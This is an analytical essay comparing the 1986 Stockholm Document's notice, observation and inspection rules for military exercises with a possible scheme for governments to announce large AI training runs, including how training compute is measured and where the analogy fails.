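# Advance notice of large AI training runs on the model of the 1986 Stockholm Document

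## The 1986 Stockholm rules, and what a training run is

The Stockholm Document is a September 1986 agreement among 35 states about large military exercises in Europe. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European country except Albania took part. Each promised to announce its large exercises 42 days ahead, send the others a calendar of them every year, forecast the biggest ones even earlier, and let foreign officers observe. The agreement did not reduce armies or ban weapons. Diplomats call such an agreement a confidence-building measure, meaning one that lets rivals see what the other side is doing without limiting its forces.

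A small number of companies now carry out training runs, the computations that produce or substantially improve an AI model. The largest runs occupy very big data centres for weeks or months, and outsiders find them about as hard to interpret as a military exercise. If governments agreed to announce these runs to one another, as they once announced exercises, some parts of the 1986 design might carry over well and others badly. To tell which, we need to know fairly exactly what the states agreed, why they agreed to it, and what happens in a training run.

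### What the rules were for

During the Cold War, NATO, led by the United States, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, faced each other across the middle of Europe. Both held exercises every year, some with tens of thousands of soldiers. An army preparing to attack has to call up reservists, bring fuel and ammunition forward, set up communications and gather its units in one place, and an army that is only practising does much the same. The two differ mostly in what the commanders intend, which satellites can't see even when they can count the tanks.

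An exercise could hide an attack. Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, describe this as a standard technique of deception. Their main case is Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Warsaw Pact exercises served as cover for massing troops in and around the country before the Soviet invasion. For one of these exercises, Neman, the Soviet Union called up reservists, mobilised civilian resources and deployed troops across Poland with the supplies to sustain them. Exercises could also exert pressure without an invasion. Soviet troops held large manoeuvres in East Germany during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Warsaw Pact forces held them around Poland during its political turmoil in 1980–81.

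The opposite danger was that one side would mistake a genuine exercise for the start of a war. The historian Beatrice Heuser writes that Western governments thought the defensive purpose of their own exercises was obvious, while people in the East saw a possible cover for surprise attack. In the early 1980s a command post exercise, in which headquarters practise and few combat troops move, prompted a Soviet nuclear alert. Recent historians mostly think that escalation to nuclear war was unlikely even then. The episode is still a problem for any approach based on counting soldiers, because a rule that applied only to large formations in the field would probably have missed this exercise.

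### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Governments proposed ways to reduce the fear of surprise attack before they agreed on any rules. In 1955 President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union an "open skies" agreement that would let each side fly over the other's territory and check its military data. Moscow denounced the offer as an attempt to legitimise spying. A 1958 conference on surprise attack in Geneva also failed. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes these failures to deep distrust and to a Soviet preference for broad political declarations over the technical military measures that Western governments wanted. The same disagreement arose in Stockholm thirty years later.

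The first working rules came out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), talks among 35 states that opened in Helsinki in July 1973. Military matters were a minor part of the talks. By Lachowski's account, negotiators first included confidence-building measures to justify the word "security" in the conference's title. According to a US government paper in the Ford Library, the smaller European countries urged these measures, which the paper describes as "modest but significant". The Soviet Union accepted them reluctantly. It had the larger conventional forces in Europe, and tight rules on exercises would have made it harder to put pressure on restive allies.

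The heads of the 35 governments signed the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* on 1 August 1975. It called on each state to notify all the others of any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before it began. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe was expected to give notice only for manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left Moscow and most of the Soviet Union outside the rule. Each host decided whom to invite as an observer and what the observer could see. Under the Act, notification "rests upon a voluntary basis". Lachowski calls this a "double voluntariness", because the Final Act as a whole was also a political undertaking and not a treaty.

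Governments made some use of these rules. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, reports in an article for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, that states announced 72 large manoeuvres and 53 smaller exercises between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of the large manoeuvres, under narrow restrictions, and 19 of the smaller exercises. Blackwill and Legro count 69 NATO announcements in the Helsinki period, 36 of them for exercises below the 25,000-troop threshold, which NATO did not have to announce. They count 28 from the Warsaw Pact, 4 of them below the threshold.

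Lachowski thinks little of the Soviet record in the Helsinki years but still calls it formally correct. The information the Warsaw Pact gave was incomplete and unclear, and it generally did not invite observers from NATO states. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, a news report from the end of the Stockholm conference, described compliance over the Helsinki years as "spotty to non-existent". That is too harsh a description of whether states gave notice at all, but a fairer one of how useful the notices were.

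The worst cases date from the Polish crisis. In the spring of 1981 the Warsaw Pact gave no notice of Soyuz-81, an exercise in Poland involving four of its armies, claiming that it stayed below 25,000 troops. That autumn Moscow announced another manoeuvre but left out its name and its size, apparently about 100,000 troops, and described the location so loosely that it covered an area about as large as Poland. A procedure meant to reassure neighbouring countries had become another way to frighten them, and nobody had the right to inspect the exercises.

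The next CSCE review meeting, in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983, set tougher terms for a new conference. Any measures the conference adopted had to be militarily significant, verifiable and politically binding, meaning that governments accepted them as commitments but nobody could enforce them as a treaty. They also had to apply to all of Europe as far as the Ural Mountains, which replaced the 250-kilometre strip with the entire European part of the Soviet Union.

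The Stockholm conference opened on 17 January 1984. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the outline of what followed. A week after the opening NATO tabled six measures:

- an exchange of information on where each side's forces were and how they were organised
- annual forecasts of exercises
- 45 days' notice of each exercise, at much lower thresholds than Helsinki's
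- observers at every exercise a state announced
- on-site inspection
- better communications between governments

The delegations then argued for some eighteen months about whether the conference should adopt declarations, as the Soviet Union and its allies wanted, or concrete measures. They began negotiating details only after they formed working groups at the end of 1985. Agreement came within reach in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspection on its own soil.

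NATO got most of its list, but it settled for 42 days' notice and for observers at only the larger exercises, and it failed to get the annual exchange of data on forces. The size thresholds were the main East–West issue of the last three days. The Los Angeles Times reported that NATO accepted higher figures than it had pushed for, while the Soviet side lowered its own slightly. The Madrid terms required the conference to end on 19 September. When the delegates saw that they would overrun, they agreed to stop the clock, and they adopted the text on 22 September but dated it 19 September. The measures took effect on 1 January 1987.

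### The 1986 provisions as a ladder

Under the Stockholm Document, a state planning a small military exercise has no obligations to the other states. As the number of troops rises, it has more obligations and must meet them earlier.

| What sets off the duty | What the state owed the other 34 | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | Written notice at least 42 days before the start | 29, 31.1.1 |
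| 3,000 troops in an amphibious landing or a parachute drop | The same 42 days' notice | 29, 31.2.1 |
| 17,000 troops | An invitation to observers from every other state, up to two from each | 38.4, 41 |
| 5,000 troops in a landing or a drop | The same invitation | 38.4, 41 |
| Any exercise large enough to need notice | An entry in an annual calendar, due by 15 November for the following year | 55 |
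| More than 40,000 troops | No such exercise unless it stood in that calendar (the one-year rule); early details by 15 November of the second year before | 59, 61 |
| More than 75,000 troops | No such exercise unless the state had sent those early details in time (the two-year rule) | 59, 60 |
| Another state's doubt about compliance | Acceptance of an inspection, with no right of refusal, up to three times a year | 65–72 |

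The first threshold, for notification, applied only if the troops formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments, so 13,000 soldiers scattered across a country did not count. The notice followed a fixed form that covered the name and purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the level of command, the numbers of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters, a map area with coordinates, and dates for each phase. This form left much less room for concealment than the vague Soviet notice of autumn 1981.

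Amphibious landings and parachute drops have much lower thresholds than ordinary ground exercises. Norway, which faced large Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula, insisted on the rule for amphibious exercises. The Stockholm thresholds therefore reflect both the size of an activity and what a neighbour had reason to fear from that kind of activity.

Once an exercise reached 17,000 troops, the host state had to let other states observe it. Observers were guests at an exercise the host had already announced, whereas inspectors came at the demand of another state that doubted the rules were being kept.

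The copy of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) on the website of CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, misprints this threshold as 7,000 in paragraph 38.4. The State Department's text has 17,000, and so do Richter, Blackwill and Legro, and the newspaper report from the time. The lower figure also conflicts with the rest of the document, because states sent out the invitations together with the notice, and an ordinary ground exercise of 7,000 troops needed no notice.

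Below the 40,000-troop threshold, a state that planned an exercise late could still hold it, provided that it told the other states. Above the 40,000 and 75,000 thresholds, a state that had missed the deadline had to cancel or shrink the exercise. For an exercise on 1 January, however, the "one-year" rule required only 47 days' notice, and the "two-year" rule only thirteen and a half months.

Alerts, in which commanders surprise their own soldiers to test how fast they can move, were an exception. The state gave notice when the troops set out rather than six weeks ahead, and it had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The one-year rule limited the size of these alerts. A state could call an alert for 20,000 soldiers and notify the other states as it began, but not for 50,000 unless the exercise was already in the calendar.

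In the autumn of 1987, American troops who had flown in for NATO's yearly reinforcement exercise joined allied forces in West Germany for Certain Strike, an exercise with 78,000 soldiers in all. At that size the rules required 42 days' notice, observers, a calendar entry and a forecast made two calendar years earlier. Such a forecast was impossible because the agreement was only a year old. A statement annexed to the document therefore let states hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops in 1987 if they listed them in a first calendar by 15 December 1986.

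Western military experts expected the lower threshold to produce about 80 announcements a year from the Warsaw Pact. Blackwill and Legro count 36 for 1987 and 1988 together, which was still more than in the whole Helsinki period. They see two possible reasons for the increase. The Warsaw Pact may have held many exercises under 25,000 troops before 1987 without announcing them, in which case the lower threshold revealed activity that was already there. Or the Soviet Union may have inflated its numbers to advertise its new openness, which would mean some of the transparency was for show. US officials claimed to have seen evidence that the Pact was grouping unrelated activities to make them large enough to announce. The public figures are not enough to determine which reason mattered more.

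Paragraph 101 makes all of these measures politically binding, as the Madrid terms had required. Little had changed in law since Helsinki, because the measures were still promises that no court could enforce. But they were no longer described as voluntary, and states could now send inspectors to check whether others were complying. The same states later replaced the Stockholm Document with a series of Vienna Documents, which kept its core.

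### What a training run is

The Stockholm rules depend on numbers of troops and tanks, which a general can count before a military activity and a foreigner can roughly check during it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation in a training run.

An AI model here means a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, has billions or even trillions of them. The parameters determine what output the computer calculates from a given input. They start out random, so the output is gibberish at first, and training is the process of adjusting them.

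Training a language model works roughly like this. Software cuts text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text and uses the current parameters to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It compares those probabilities with the actual next token to measure the error. Then it works backwards through the model to find whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the model's abilities come from that repetition rather than being written in by hand.

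Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a measure of speed. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

The total follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. For a standard language model, each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more on the way back. So:

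total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

There is also a way to reach the total from the hardware. Developers train on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors or close relatives of them, which do a great many multiplications at once. A strong chip of 2023 had a top speed of around 10^15 FLOP/s. One chip is hopelessly slow for the job, so developers link thousands of them, and for the largest runs tens or hundreds of thousands, with very fast cables inside one data centre or a few neighbouring ones. Such a group is a cluster. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another and so never reach their top speed on average. The sum is then:

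total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each × share of top speed they reach × seconds of running

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 such chips running at 40% of top speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. One chip running at the same 40% would need more than 24,000 years to do the same work.

Developers usually divide training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge mass of text, which gives it broad knowledge of language and the world. In post-training, developers refine the model in several ways. They train it further on examples of good answers. They have people or other models rate its answers, then adjust its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a program scores the attempts, and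 training strengthens whatever led to a good score. For years post-training took a small fraction of the total computation, but reinforcement learning has taken a growing share with the "reasoning" models that have appeared since 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

This makes the start and end of a training run harder to identify than those of a military exercise, in which soldiers leave their barracks on one date and go home on another. A developer may pre-train a model in the spring, post-train it in the summer, train the same parameters further months later, and sell each version under a different name. The definition at the start of this section, a computation that produces or substantially improves a model, covers all of these phases but doesn't settle where one run stops and the next begins.

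Governments worry about what a model can do, and one reason to count computation is that more of it tends to produce more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation. Models with lower prediction error have tended to perform better on practical tasks, though the improvement has not followed a fixed schedule.

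The other reason is that a developer can't measure what a model can do until at least part of the training is over, but it must plan the amount of computation beforehand, because it has to reserve the cluster and pay for it. A rule about advance notice needs a quantity that is known in advance, as troop numbers were in 1986. Troop numbers, too, were only a stand-in for what the neighbours wanted to know.

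A training run's size in FLOP is a rough stand-in for the ability of the model it produces. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above. Chinchilla was trained with about as much computation as the company's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test they compared. The two runs were about the same size in FLOP but produced models of clearly different ability, because the researchers had learned to use the computation more sensibly.

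### Whether anyone has proposed the transfer

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the whole 1986 design to AI. Laws in the European Union and California attach duties to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. This compute threshold plays the same role as the 1986 threshold of 13,000 troops for military exercises. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) discusses confidence-building measures for AI, but focuses more on military uses of AI than on training models. Neither the laws nor the paper comes close to a full equivalent, in which governments would notify each other of training runs, exchange calendars and long-range forecasts, and accept observers and inspectors, with heavier duties for larger runs. Any such system, with thresholds in FLOP instead of troops, is for now an illustration, and no government has proposed one.

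## What advance notice is meant to prevent, and whether a training run is like an exercise

Writing on confidence-building measures, AI races and sabotage contains parts of a case for announcing training runs. To judge whether those parts fit together, we first need to distinguish notice between rivals from two similar kinds of rule.

### Notice, limits and safety rules

Lachowski points out that the governments that invented confidence-building measures never agreed on a definition of them. The UN's disarmament office describes them as planned procedures that prevent hostilities and escalation, ease military tension and build trust between countries. Puscas treats this as a standard definition in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), but it is broad enough to include, for example, a football match between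 two garrisons. Lachowski quotes a narrower definition from a 1983 volume edited by Karl Birnbaum, which describes confidence building as "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats".

The tighter definition sets three conditions. The other side must fear a particular threat, such as a surprise attack. The information must bear on whether that threat is present. And the other side must have some reason to believe the information, which a general assurance of goodwill doesn't supply.

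Lachowski distinguishes "structural" arms control, which limits how many soldiers and weapons a state has, from "operational" arms control, which tries to remove misperceptions about what the state is doing with them. Most of the Stockholm Document is operational. Puscas cites it as an example of a constraint because it tied the number of troops in an exercise to prior notice, but that rule restricted surprise exercises without limiting the size of armies.

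Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that domestic AI rules govern dealings between companies and consumers, while confidence-building measures address risks between states. Their *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, has the same title as the UNIDIR report.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a treaty with limits, such as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the run might need inspectors' approval or be illegal. Under the kind of safety regulation that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches, the company would tell its own government about the run. In time it might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that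 the run is acceptably safe, and wait for permission. Under a confidence-building measure, the company's government would tell a rival government about the run, and the run would go ahead even if the rival objected.

The company could fill in nearly the same form each time, but who reads it and whether the reader can say no would differ.

### A case for notice in four premises

The argument for notice between rival governments goes roughly like this:

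1. Each government is unsure what the other side is training, and when.
2. This uncertainty leads it to assume the worst, and so to hurry its own side's work or threaten to sabotage the other's.
3. Advance notice removes part of the uncertainty.
4. Notice costs the government that gives it less than it gains.

If all of these are true, two rivals do better by notifying each other than by keeping quiet. Notice here means a message, sent some weeks before a large run begins, that gives the run's size, place, dates and stated purpose. A government gains mostly from the notices it receives in return, so this is a reason to exchange notices but not a reason to go first.

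### Uncertainty and haste

Rivals are probably unsure how advanced each other's AI is. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025), a paper on military AI, gives several reasons. Private companies lead the development of AI, which makes it harder to judge how advanced a state is. The same system can serve civilian and military purposes. And older arms control relied on physical inspections and satellite images, which reveal much less about AI systems than about missiles.

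A large data centre is easier to find than a piece of software because it needs land, a power supply and cooling equipment. Finding out what its chips are doing is harder, because a cluster may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because inspectors may know where the chips are and still have to establish that nobody is using them for a large training run. In 1986 a state could see its neighbour's tanks and had to guess at the intention, but with a training run it has to guess at the activity as well.

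The uncertainty is limited because companies advertise their new data centres to investors and release most of their models publicly, so a rival can learn a good deal afterwards. It knows least about runs still in progress and models that developers keep for their own use. A government may also know too little about its own companies' plans to give notice of them.

There is less evidence that this uncertainty causes haste. Romansky suggests that it could drive armed forces to prioritize keeping up with adversaries over reducing risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about devices that would let outsiders check claims about how a developer trained a model, argues that actors who can see their peers keeping to certain norms will feel less pressure to break those norms to get ahead. Both are plausible expectations rather than findings.

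Notice might not slow anyone down much. The leading American companies compete with one another for customers and investment, and a message from Washington to Beijing would not change that. Uncertainty can also make governments careful. Shoker and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that states often hesitate to escalate because they distrust their own intelligence about adversaries, but still conclude that accurate information generally favours stability. So the premise probably holds for the part of the race that comes from governments' fear of each other, and nobody knows how large that part is.

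The sabotage half of the premise has a more developed argument behind it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Each government expects this, so none should try. The deterrence works only if rivals can see each other's projects well enough to tell an attempt at dominance from ordinary work. If they can't, they may attack a harmless run or overlook a dangerous one.

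Notice would help prevent the first of those mistakes, because a government told in advance about a routine commercial run would be less likely to take it for something worse. But it would also tell a saboteur where and when the run will take place, and the most likely saboteur is the government that receives the notice. The date may not matter much, because a large run lasts weeks or months and an attacker who already knows the site can wait. Even so, a developer who takes the threat seriously will be reluctant to hand over a schedule.

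### How a run differs from an exercise

Notice under the 1986 Stockholm Document had the narrow purpose of letting neighbouring states check whether they had been told to expect, for example, 20,000 soldiers gathering near a border. Once announcements became routine, a large unannounced gathering was itself a warning. Notice of training runs could work the same way if outsiders could detect unannounced runs, although a training run is a different sort of activity from a military exercise.

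| | Large exercise in 1986 | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | An army under government orders | Usually a private company |
| What a satellite can see | Troops and tanks in the field | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| When a rival has most to fear | While the troops are assembled | After the run, when people put the model to use |
| What is left at the end | Better-practised soldiers | A model that its owner can copy, improve and use for years |
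| How a rival knows it is over | The units go home | No clear sign, and post-training may continue |

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a training run leaves a lasting asset. A genuine military exercise doesn't hurt the neighbours. When the troops go back to barracks, the balance of forces is about where it was, and the fear can subside. A training run can match its notice exactly and still leave a rival worse off, because the state that gave notice now has a more capable model.

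One reply is that governments already give notice of an activity with lasting military results. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, mention that Russia continued to share information about its missile launches with the United States during the invasion of Ukraine, through a data exchange left over from the Cold War. Test launches help to improve missiles, but the exchange is meant to keep a test from being mistaken for an attack, and a training run wouldn't be mistaken for one. The example shows that rivals will sometimes announce things that make them stronger, but not that the announcement calms fear of the extra strength.

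Notice of a training run would mainly provide early warning. Before the new model existed, a government would have weeks or months to ask questions, prepare its defences or propose talks. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that shared information would help states judge whether their rivals are approaching catastrophically dangerous systems, and so when to agree on restraint. This is useful, but it doesn't fit Birnbaum's definition, because the evidence may well confirm the feared threat.

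### How much a notice would reveal

Another objection is that the size of a run reveals little about what the resulting model will do, as the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher showed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from using models that already exist. Better algorithms will also let developers do dangerous runs with less and less computation. The paper still describes restricting large runs as worth considering, because it may be more feasible than subtler rules where trust is low.

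That defence works better for notice than for limits. A limit set too low stops a harmless run that may have cost its developer a fortune to prepare, whereas a notice threshold set too low creates a few hours of paperwork. A dangerous run that falls below the threshold is just as bad under either rule, though, and perhaps worse under notice, because the rival will have been reassured by the lack of notice. Governments can use size to decide which runs to ask about, but they would need some other way to get the answers.

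The rival also has to believe what it reads. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to submit regular forms about their laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. Puscas reports that submissions have been scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger and more persistent problem. Some may declare no major change even though their biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal. Others send wrong information by accident because they are short of time or their agencies haven't coordinated, and even these honest errors can damage trust. Critics have also complained that the forms may fall behind the science. Forms about training runs could easily have the same problems, and AI changes faster than biology.

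More encouragingly, Puscas found that states have reacted sternly when another state abandoned a long-standing reporting practice, for instance in the nuclear field, even where the reporting was formally voluntary. An established habit of giving notice can therefore put some pressure on states to continue, although it takes years to form.

A rival could check part of a declaration without visiting any site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes matching every publicly available model to a training run that its developer has verifiably reported. If all of them match, no published model came from a hidden run. But a government could still train a model in secret and never publish it, and the paper acknowledges the worry that a race between governments might continue in secret. So the third premise is true, but notice would remove only some uncertainty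 about the large runs that companies carry out in the open, and little about the runs a government most wants to conceal.

### What notice costs

Military planners lose little when a rival learns the date of an exercise, but a schedule of training runs is more valuable to a rival. If a Chinese ministry learned in January that an American company would start a run in June three times larger than any before it, Chinese developers would know what pace they had to beat. American developers would learn the same from Chinese notices.

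Whether advance notice speeds up the race depends on what the recipient believed beforehand. If a government assumes its rival is about to start a run of 10^27 FLOP, a notice of 3 × 10^26 takes away a reason to hurry. If it had assumed 10^26, the same notice would be alarming. Where the second premise holds, and uncertain governments assume the worst, an honest notice can hardly make matters worse, because the truth is no more frightening than the guess. But where a government has underestimated its rival, notice gives it a reason to speed up. Supporters of notice can't argue that rivals are racing out of exaggerated fear while also accepting that they underestimate each other.

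The content of the notice also matters. Shoker and colleagues observe in the 2023 proceedings that research into making models safer is largely separate from research into making them perform better, which is why companies often publish the former and guard the latter. Companies also guard the size and timing of training runs. But a run's total computation reveals nothing about its algorithms or training data, and a notice could give a broad range for the size rather than an exact figure. Such a notice would still do companies some harm, though probably less than a leak of their methods would.

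Governments have their own reasons to be reluctant to give notice. Shoker and colleagues write that states often avoid security agreements that require much transparency about national capabilities. They cite the Chinese military's refusal of a hotline call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States had found a Chinese balloon over its territory. Some researchers attributed the refusal to the Chinese military's view that confidence-building measures and transparency are disadvantageous. If they are right, a government that thinks it is behind, or wants others to stay unsure how far ahead it is, may decide that giving notice would do it more harm than good.

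The United States may also have failed to give notice when it deployed about 40,000 troops for a NATO exercise in 1983. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, suggests that the United States may never have notified Moscow under the Helsinki rules because it classed the deployment as a "movement" and not a "manoeuvre". The post's author had not yet obtained the cables that would settle the matter.

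The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, or at least the most dependent on politics. The Soviet reversal on inspection in 1986 was also a political decision.

### When the announcement is the threat

An activity can intimidate even if it is announced correctly. In August 1980, as strikes spread across Poland, East Germany's official media reported that the first of 40,000 Warsaw Pact troops were arriving for "Brotherhood in Arms 80", an exercise planned for early September. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Warsaw Pact forces gather for exercise*, East German newspapers took care to mention that commanders had planned it well in advance, apparently to allay suspicion of a link with the unrest. Several Soviet divisions were due to cross Poland to join the exercise.

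East Germany gave notice of the exercise, as the Helsinki rules asked, but a confidential NATO report (1980) called the notice's content poor. It was vague about the area and the units taking part and left out the exact dates, and East Germany invited no observers. Polish strikers could learn from the notice that a large force was gathering beside their country, but little that would have reassured them.

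The Warsaw Pact's earlier Soyuz exercises had been practice for headquarters staff. According to the CIA (1983), the Soviet General Staff planned Soyuz-80 as the first to include troop units and scheduled it for 9 December, as cover for an intervention in Poland with fifteen divisions. Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, expected that this operation too would probably be announced under the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders called it off, but the plan shows that a state could use a notice for the kind of deception that notices are supposed to prevent.

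A government could use a training run in a similar way. During a dispute, it might truthfully announce a run ten times larger than any before to show its rival what it can afford. It might also exaggerate. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2024 that without empirical testing, states could bluff about their AI capabilities, and Blackwill and Legro raised the same suspicion about Soviet troop numbers in 1987 and 1988.

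The best defence against this is an early deadline. An exercise scheduled in November can't be a response to a strike that breaks out the following August, so a long-standing calendar entry is weaker evidence of a threat than a sudden announcement in a crisis. The fixed form of 1986 would also have made it clear how little the notice for Brotherhood in Arms contained. Divisions on the border can cross it the same night, while a training run can't harm anybody until it has produced a model, so announcing a run puts less immediate pressure on the other side than announcing an exercise. But early deadlines don't prevent a government from planning a show of strength a year ahead.

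### What others have recommended for AI

People have proposed confidence-building measures for AI for several years, but these rarely include notice of training runs. Participants in the 2023 workshop listed crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, and publishing documents on what a model can do and where it fails. They also listed watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), table-top exercises, and sharing datasets and tests. Nearly all of these concern existing models. In 2024, Shoker and colleagues narrowed their focus to exchanging the results of red teaming and tests, because such results reveal what a model can do with less risk of revealing how its developer built it.

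At a workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from a range of states to score ten suggestions from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Committing to write a national AI strategy was the most acceptable, scoring 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Regular talks between armed forces about risky scenarios scored 3.4 and 3.5. A new UN group of experts on confidence-building measures for AI came last, with 2.5 and 2.7, perhaps partly because small delegations already have too many meetings. The sample was limited, and Puscas warns against reading the scores as the view of all states.

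None of the ten was notice of training runs. This is a little surprising, because Puscas's own catalogue of older measures includes advance notice of spacecraft launches. Romansky's 2025 paper draws four lessons for military AI from the EU's AI Act: turn principles into practice, concentrate on risks, involve outside experts and create an oversight body. Announcing training runs is not one of them. This is probably because both lists grew out of worry about armies using AI badly, by misreading a system's behaviour or letting it escalate a crisis, while advance notice matters to people who also worry about what somebody is about to build.

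Proposals for talks between the United States and China stay close to the earlier lists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges of information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. "Plans" might include training runs, but Brookings isn't proposing that the two sides trade concessions, and it leaves red lines until some trust has returned. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects narrow measures that start with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, likewise suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors and measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. *China US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that a Chinese scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers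 exchanges on testing, joint scenario exercises, agreed terms and a channel for reporting incidents.

The proposals closest to advance notice come from writers concerned with how developers build models. The devices in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would let states verify how much computation and data a training run had used and how many parameters the model had. The paper calls informal checks of this kind a confidence-building measure, but the checks would mostly confirm what had already happened. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and send updates on the abilities of their internal models. Each government would then know where its rival could train and how capable its rival's current models were, but not when the next run would start.

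*The Closing Window* regards these exchanges as groundwork for a later system of verified limits. Confidence-building measures have long been seen this way, but the European record only partly supports that view. A treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990, four years after Stockholm, but Lachowski credits it to the political upheaval in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe and considers the earlier measures at most a catalyst.

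## What to count in place of troops and tanks

Governments that agreed to notify each other of large training runs would have to define "large," as the Stockholm negotiators did for military exercises. In brief, the negotiators chose 13,000 troops, but paragraph 31 of the Document attaches several conditions to that number, most of which have a counterpart in AI.

### How paragraph 31 works

The text the CSCE adopted set a minimum size and required a division or two brigades, which could come from different divisions. It also required the forces to be in the field, taking part in a single activity under a single operational command. The figure of 13,000 included support troops.

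The troop and tank thresholds were alternatives, so a force with few soldiers still had to give notice if it brought 300 tanks. The words "in the field" excluded exercises in which only headquarters practised. The words "at any time during the activity" meant that the troop count was the largest number present at once. An army could therefore send a different 5,000 soldiers through the same training area every week for two months, 40,000 in all, without having to give notice.

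Paragraph 31 also required notice when at least 13,000 soldiers or 300 tanks arrived from outside Europe or gathered at one point inside it. The lower threshold for landings and parachute drops applied whether or not the troops formed a division or brigades. Aircraft alone never triggered a notice, but a notice had to include them if planners expected 200 or more sorties.

One way to translate all this is as follows.

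| Element of paragraph 31 | Possible counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at any one time | Combined top speed of the chips in use, in FLOP/s |
| No equivalent | Total computation, in FLOP |
| A division, or two brigades or regiments | Chips on a network fast enough to train one model |
| A single activity under a single command | Work on one model under one developer's plan |
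| "In the field" | The run itself, without the smaller experiments before it |
| Arrival or concentration of forces | A new cluster |
| 200 aircraft sorties | Computation spent on generating training data |
| 3,000 troops in a landing or drop | A lower figure for runs of special concern |

The condition about divisions and brigades is the easiest to adapt to chips. The 1986 document did not count scattered soldiers, and chips scattered across thousands of offices can't easily train one large model, because they have to exchange data constantly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests a similar test for cloud companies. It treats a customer's use of tens of thousands of chips on a high-bandwidth network for long enough as evidence of a large training run. Just as the brigades could come from different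 divisions, chips in two data centres, or rented from two cloud companies, should count together if they train the same model.

### Total computation and the size of the cluster

The number of troops in an exercise is a headcount at one moment. The closest equivalent for a training run is the combined peak speed of the chips in use, in FLOP/s. The run's total FLOP is more like a count of soldier-days, which the 1986 rules did not use.

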